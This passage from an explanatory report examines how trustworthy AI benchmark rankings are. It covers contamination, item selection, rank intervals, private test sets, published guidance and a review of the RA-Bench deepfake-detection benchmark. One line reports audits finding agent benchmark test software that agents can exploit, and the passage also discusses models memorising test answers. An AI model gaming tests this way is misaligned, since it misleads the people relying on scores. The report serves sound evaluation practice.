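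The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.92. The same five models led both rankings and the same three came last, but the models in between scored nearly the same on the real changes. A separate test of whether the 12 models differed at all on those changes gave p = 0.07. Removing two of the 33 changes, both from a single US bank, lowered the correlation to 0.73. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the simulated test can separate strong forecasters from weak ones, but much weaker evidence that it can correctly order models with similar scores.

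Some of the real cases came from published studies, so the models might already have known their outcomes. Siddiqui and Perera disguised names and dates, but at least one model still recognised the source of 37 of the 38 cases they first considered. They asked each model about the outcomes and excluded 29 model-case pairs in which the model seemed to know the answer. When they also excluded every case whose source a model had recognised, the correlation was 0.83. They set the main criteria for agreement before running the benchmark but chose the final 33 cases after seeing its results. Siddiqui's company, Afterflow, keeps the simulator and the real cases private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from repeating the comparison.

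Part of the agreement may come from how well models estimate their own uncertainty. Each forecast includes a range that should contain the true effect 80% of the time. The score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which it misses the true effect, and lower is better. If the true effect is 4, a range from 1 to 3 scores 2 + 10 × 1 = 12, while a range from 0 to 5 scores 5. A model that gives wide ranges can therefore beat one whose ranges are too narrow, both in the simulator and on real changes. Models whose ranges contained the true effect more often in the simulator also tended to do so on real changes (correlation 0.78).

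The real cases tested only the models' forecasts, whereas the models had also chosen plans for the fictional banks. Models that forecast well didn't always plan well. GPT-6 Luna improved on a forecast of no effect by 59%, close to Claude Haiku 5.5's 62%, but its plans saved only 0.7% of a bank's costs on average, while Haiku's saved at least 5%. A company that wants a model to choose its changes would need evidence from plans that real call centres had carried out.

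## What should evaluators report to make a ranking trustworthy?

Most leaderboards give readers much less information for judging results than Siddiqui and Perera's comparison of simulated and real call centres. Outsiders can't rerun that comparison, but they can still judge it because the researchers gave an interval for the correlation and disclosed that they chose the final cases after seeing the benchmark's results.

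The table lists ten things evaluators can report, each addressing a particular way a ranking can fail. A missing item limits what readers can conclude, but it doesn't mean the ranking is wrong.

| What to report | How the ranking could fail | What a reader can conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the claim is about a score, an order or a capability | Readers infer more than the evidence supports | Only that the methods got these scores on these items |
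| The generator's code, version and settings, or the rules for collecting and labelling items | The recipe happens to suit one method | The order applies to one recipe, and nobody can say which other data resemble it |
| How developers selected the items, and which models they used | Selection by failure handicaps those models | A model's low score may come from the selection |
| Results for each source and level of difficulty | The mean hides reversals | The order applies only to the same mix of items |
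| The score of a trivial baseline that uses the known shortcut | Methods rely on the shortcut | A high score is weak evidence of skill |
| Paired differences and rank intervals | Chance decides the order | Methods with similar scores may be tied |
| Overlap between the test items and training data | Some methods have seen the answers | A lead may come from memory, especially if the model is newer than the test |
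| The number of attempts and variants | The developer published the luckiest one | The winning score is probably too high |
| Thresholds and tuning budget | One method got more careful preparation | The order may reflect the preparation |
| Agreement with a differently generated test set | The order exists only on this benchmark | There is no direct evidence that it holds elsewhere |

### The claim and the recipe

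Evaluators should decide what they want to claim before they run the test, because the claim determines what other evidence they need. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States and the European Union. Its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to state what the definition leaves out.

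*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), also asks evaluators to report the context of use. One evaluator may want to know how a model responds to a typical user who asks once, and another how it responds to an attacker who rephrases a forbidden request hundreds of times. Two models could rank differently in these settings, so an evaluator who calls one "safer" needs to say which setting they mean.

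If a program generates the test set, evaluators should report the code, its version, the range of every setting and any known patterns in the output, such as varsortability in causal discovery. If people collect the items, evaluators should report the sources, dates, filters and labelling instructions. ISED shows why dates matter with a question asking who the current prime minister of Canada is. If the prime minister changes after the developers write the answer key, a model with newer knowledge will answer correctly but be marked wrong, while an older model will be marked right.

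When benchmark developers use models to select items, they should name the models and record which ones failed each item. Readers can then check whether the ranking changes when they leave out the items selected because one company's models failed them.

### Results for every item

An evaluator can cover several rows of the table by publishing a file of each method's result on each item, with labels for the item's source and difficulty. Readers can then calculate paired differences, rank intervals and results for any subgroup, which they can't do from a list of averages.

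Confidence intervals for single scores are a weaker substitute. ISED recommends them for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval for its score runs from 74% to 89%. A model with 87 correct answers has an overlapping interval, so it may be no better. But intervals can also overlap when the paired gap is well beyond chance, as with methods A and B earlier, so a reader who sees only the intervals might wrongly call this a tie.

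Readers also need to know which items are faulty. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The audit trail is a record that accompanies every score and covers:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- requirements that the tests enforce but the tasks don't mention
- steps to keep test items out of training data, and the uncertainty that remains
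- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, when it stopped supporting SWE-bench Verified. In July, it audited Pro's public tasks, and five software engineers reviewed each suspicious one. It found about 30% of the tasks broken and retracted its recommendation. Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published the overall finding but not the labels for individual tasks.

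Without those labels, nobody can work out how the models rank on the sound tasks. If exactly 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no broken one scores 70%. A model that scores 80.3% must have gained at least 10 points from broken tasks, perhaps by remembering the original fixes. Its score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72%, if it passed all the broken ones, to 100%, if it passed about a third of them. For a rival that scores 75% overall, the range is 64% to 100%, so either model could be better on the sound tasks.

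Results for each item also help buyers who have a particular use in mind. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches more than 20 benchmark suites for items relevant to a given use. The tool finds far fewer items for programming in Go than in Python, so a high average on "programming" may be little help to someone who writes Go. An automatic judge rated 89% of the tool's top 20 results at least partly relevant for broad topics, but only 56% for concrete applications, so a buyer should read the items before using them to rank models.

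Evaluators should list the trivial baseline on the leaderboard as an ordinary entry, so that readers can see which methods it beats. In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) recommends a related check for AI agent benchmarks, which is to test the scoring with control submissions. If an empty answer passes, for example, the scoring is faulty. Steunebrink notes that audits of widely used agent benchmarks often find incomplete checks and test software that an agent can exploit.

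### Attempts, tuning and training data

The top score among several variants is partly luck, as with the 27 versions on Chatbot Arena. If every variant has a true accuracy of 80% and their errors on a 500-item test are independent, the top score is too high by an average of about 2 percentage points with five variants, 3 with 20 and 4.5 with 100. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many variants there were.

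Tuning is harder to compare, because identical treatment isn't always fair. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to score every model's answers by the same rules, but it allows different prompts when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. Evaluators should then put similar effort into each model. If a company tries 20 prompts on its own model and one on each rival, the comparison is unfair even if the scoring rules are the same. The network also asks evaluators to record each change to the procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

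Evaluators should also report who set a detector's threshold and on which data. Wu and Keogh disclosed that they used the labels to set their one-line anomaly rules, so readers knew not to compare the result with an ordinary detector's score.

When evaluators disclose overlap between training and test data, readers can adjust a ranking themselves. Yu and colleagues disclosed that PE-518 had trained on part of one benchmark, so readers could leave that benchmark out and see that PE-518 still ranked first. Developers of large language models usually give less detail. Ganhotra quotes a note in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 that "labs have noted evidence of memorization" on SWE-bench Pro, and a similar footnote from Anthropic. To judge whether the ranking holds, readers would also need every model's score without the problems suspected of being memorized.

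An evaluator with access to the training data can also report scores separately for items that resemble it and items that don't. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that did this for two sets of short programming problems and found gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, because the problems most like the training data may also be the most ordinary and so the easiest. Still, if one model's gap is much larger than those of other models, its leaderboard rank is doubtful.

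### Agreement with a second test set

Two tests of the same subject can rank models very differently. Diddee and colleagues found that the best models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could fall almost to last place on sentence-completion items about the same religion. Format may matter as much as knowledge here, but a reader who saw only the first leaderboard would not have known that the ranking could change or that format might be a reason.

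Evaluators should rank the methods again on a second test set from a different generator or source, and decide in advance which of its results will count. They should report the rank correlation between the two test sets with its uncertainty interval, the number of methods compared, and where the original leader ranks on the second set.

It should also say how closely each test agrees with another sample from its own source. If r₁₂ is the correlation between scores on the two tests, and r₁₁ and r₂₂ are the correlations between two independent samples from each source, a standard correction for noise is

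r = r₁₂ / √(r₁₁ × r₂₂).

With r₁₂ = 0.60, r₁₁ = 0.80 and r₂₂ = 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.71, so noise explains some of the disagreement in this example, but most of it remains. The formula applies to correlations between scores, not to Kendall's tau, and with only a few methods it can give values above 1.

### What published guidance asks for

Bean and colleagues reviewed language-model benchmarks and made eight recommendations, with a checklist, for benchmark developers. Developers should define the ability they are testing, measure only that ability, choose representative items, explain any reuse of older data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each skipped item.

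The checklist and the table both cover the claim, the items, contamination and statistics. The checklist leaves out how many variants of a method its developer tried and how much tuning each method received, probably because it is for people who build benchmarks, not people who compete on them. It usefully adds error analysis, because if a model fails mainly by putting correct answers in the wrong format, its low rank is weak evidence about the ability being tested.

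The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has draft guidance on the same subject. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026, with comments open until March 31. The voluntary guidance covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST's list of news from early December 2026 doesn't include a final version.

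Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports much of the draft. The draft advises evaluators to consider publishing results for each item, to qualify their claims and, as an emerging practice, to release transcripts of what the models did. The Princeton researchers, who had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement instead of an optional setting. Of two agents with the same accuracy, one may always fail the same tasks while the other fails different tasks each time, and a buyer can plan around the first kind of failure much more easily.

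NIST's report on the statistics, AI 800-3, also recommends that evaluators state the statistical model behind their analysis, and illustrates this with 22 language models on three benchmarks. The agency's newest draft on evaluation, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) It covers studies of uplift, which measure how much AI helps people carry out a task. Such studies may be more relevant to a decision than a leaderboard, but they don't settle how to rank methods on a shared test set.

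The international network's document builds on NIST's draft but leaves out how to build new tests and how to interpret results, both of which matter a great deal for whether a ranking holds on other test sets. In its post, ISED covers interpretation and asks evaluators to disclose any relationship with the developers of the systems they test. It would be sensible to add that disclosure to the table as an eleventh row, because many comparisons in published papers come from people who built one of the competing methods.

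### How often evaluators comply

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or output length limit. The median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the items in the paper's reporting scheme.

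When developers and outsiders reported the same result, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of the settings fields and the developers filled in none.

Independent checks were also rare, as 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences of this size can easily reorder models near the top of a leaderboard. They may come from different settings rather than mistakes, but with so many settings unreported, readers often can't tell.

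These figures probably understate how much developers disclose. Reuel and colleagues' software uses structured records and benchmark documents, which may omit settings that a developer described in a technical report. The 96.5% also includes results with only one missing setting. But anyone who compared models using the same records would lack the same information.

Bean and colleagues' review covers papers at leading conferences up to 2024, which should be among the more careful work. It also found that 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. So at most about a third of the papers made the kind of comparison in the last row of the table, and many of those may not have compared rankings. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a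 scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

It is much harder to find out how often developers disclose the number of variants they tried, because outsiders can't count unpublished attempts.

### What openness costs

A private test set makes it harder to train on the answers or tune a method to them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, starting with models that process both images and text. Several independent testers already do something similar.

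When a test set is private, outsiders can't look for faults in it. Researchers found GenImage's compression shortcut and BigVul's wrong labels because they could open the files. If those benchmarks had been private, their leaderboards might still look convincing. Ghosh (2026) argues more generally, in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, that private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinise or build on.

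Tests that a company keeps private and runs on its own models are the weakest evidence. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, which reported 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for the previous model. The announcement didn't describe the tasks or give results for other companies' models, so readers can tell that OpenAI measured an improvement but not how GPT-5.5 ranks against its rivals.

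ISED recommends publishing part of a test and having an impartial organisation keep the rest private. Evaluators can then compare scores on the two parts, as Artificial Analysis can with AA-Omniscience. The right split is an open question, but ISED argues that the private part has to be large because developers can use published items to generate similar training data.

Keeping a large part of the benchmark private also makes inflated scores easier to detect. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and a model would score 80% without contamination. If only 100 items are private, the gap between the model's public and private scores has a standard error of 4.2 points, so inflation of less than about 8 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 500 private items, that threshold falls to about 5 points. Outsiders could then check only half of the items, although the organisation could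 give trusted researchers access to the rest and publish old items when it replaces them.

When a program generates the test data, releasing its code lets critics find patterns such as the rising variance in causal discovery benchmarks, but it also gives developers unlimited training data from the same source. Keeping the random seeds secret stops a method from memorising the test items, but not from learning the patterns the program produces. An evaluator could publish the code and keep some test settings secret, such as the shape of the graphs. A method that had learned only the usual patterns would then be more likely to lose its lead.

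Detailed breakdowns also let developers quote whichever result looks best. Suppose ten methods are equally good and a benchmark reports separate results for nine generators. If the results are independent, any given method has a 61% chance of coming first on at least one generator by luck. With 44 categories, the chance is 99%. Evaluators should still publish the breakdowns, because they show real reversals such as DirectLiNGAM's win over FLOP on chains. They should name the main comparison in advance, publish all the breakdowns together and give an interval for each result. Anyone who quotes a single category should say how many there were.

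### RA-Bench against the list

RA-Bench, the benchmark of fake crisis footage, reports its recipe well. Liang and colleagues released the data and code, named the nine generators, and documented the sources, generation settings and test procedure. However, five of the generators are closed-source, so their owners may change or withdraw them. Other researchers can reuse the saved clips but may not be able to make new ones in exactly the same way.

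Liang and colleagues are also fairly clear about how they selected items. They built a harder subset from the 633 fakes that all five human reviewers labelled as real. On it, the seven conventional detectors had an average AUC of 47.5%, and Gemini's balanced accuracy was about 55%. Because the selection was based on human errors, it doesn't put a detector at a disadvantage by singling out clips that detector had failed. But the reviewers recognised only 40.7% of the fakes from Seedance 2.0 and 45.1% of those from Kling, compared with 68.6% for the open-source generators overall. The subset probably contains a large share of clips from Seedance 2.0 and Kling, so a ranking on it partly reflects how well each detector handles those two generators.

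For the full benchmark, Liang and colleagues report results by generator and repeat part of the test with other random seeds. They also test a known shortcut by replacing Skyra's timestamps with frame numbers. However, they list only detectors and general-purpose models, with no trivial baseline. The clips keep each generator's own resolution and frame rate, so a program that used only those two properties would show how well they distinguish generated clips from real ones.

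The evidence for the detectors' ranking is less complete. The paper's summary of its findings reports that rankings change across generators but gives no rank intervals or rank correlation. Liang and colleagues compare the results with a differently built benchmark, which few evaluators do. But the public ranking covers only one generator and may include differently trained versions of the detectors, so readers can't always tell whether the new footage changed a detector's rank.

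Now that the clips are public, developers of new detectors should say whether they trained on them.
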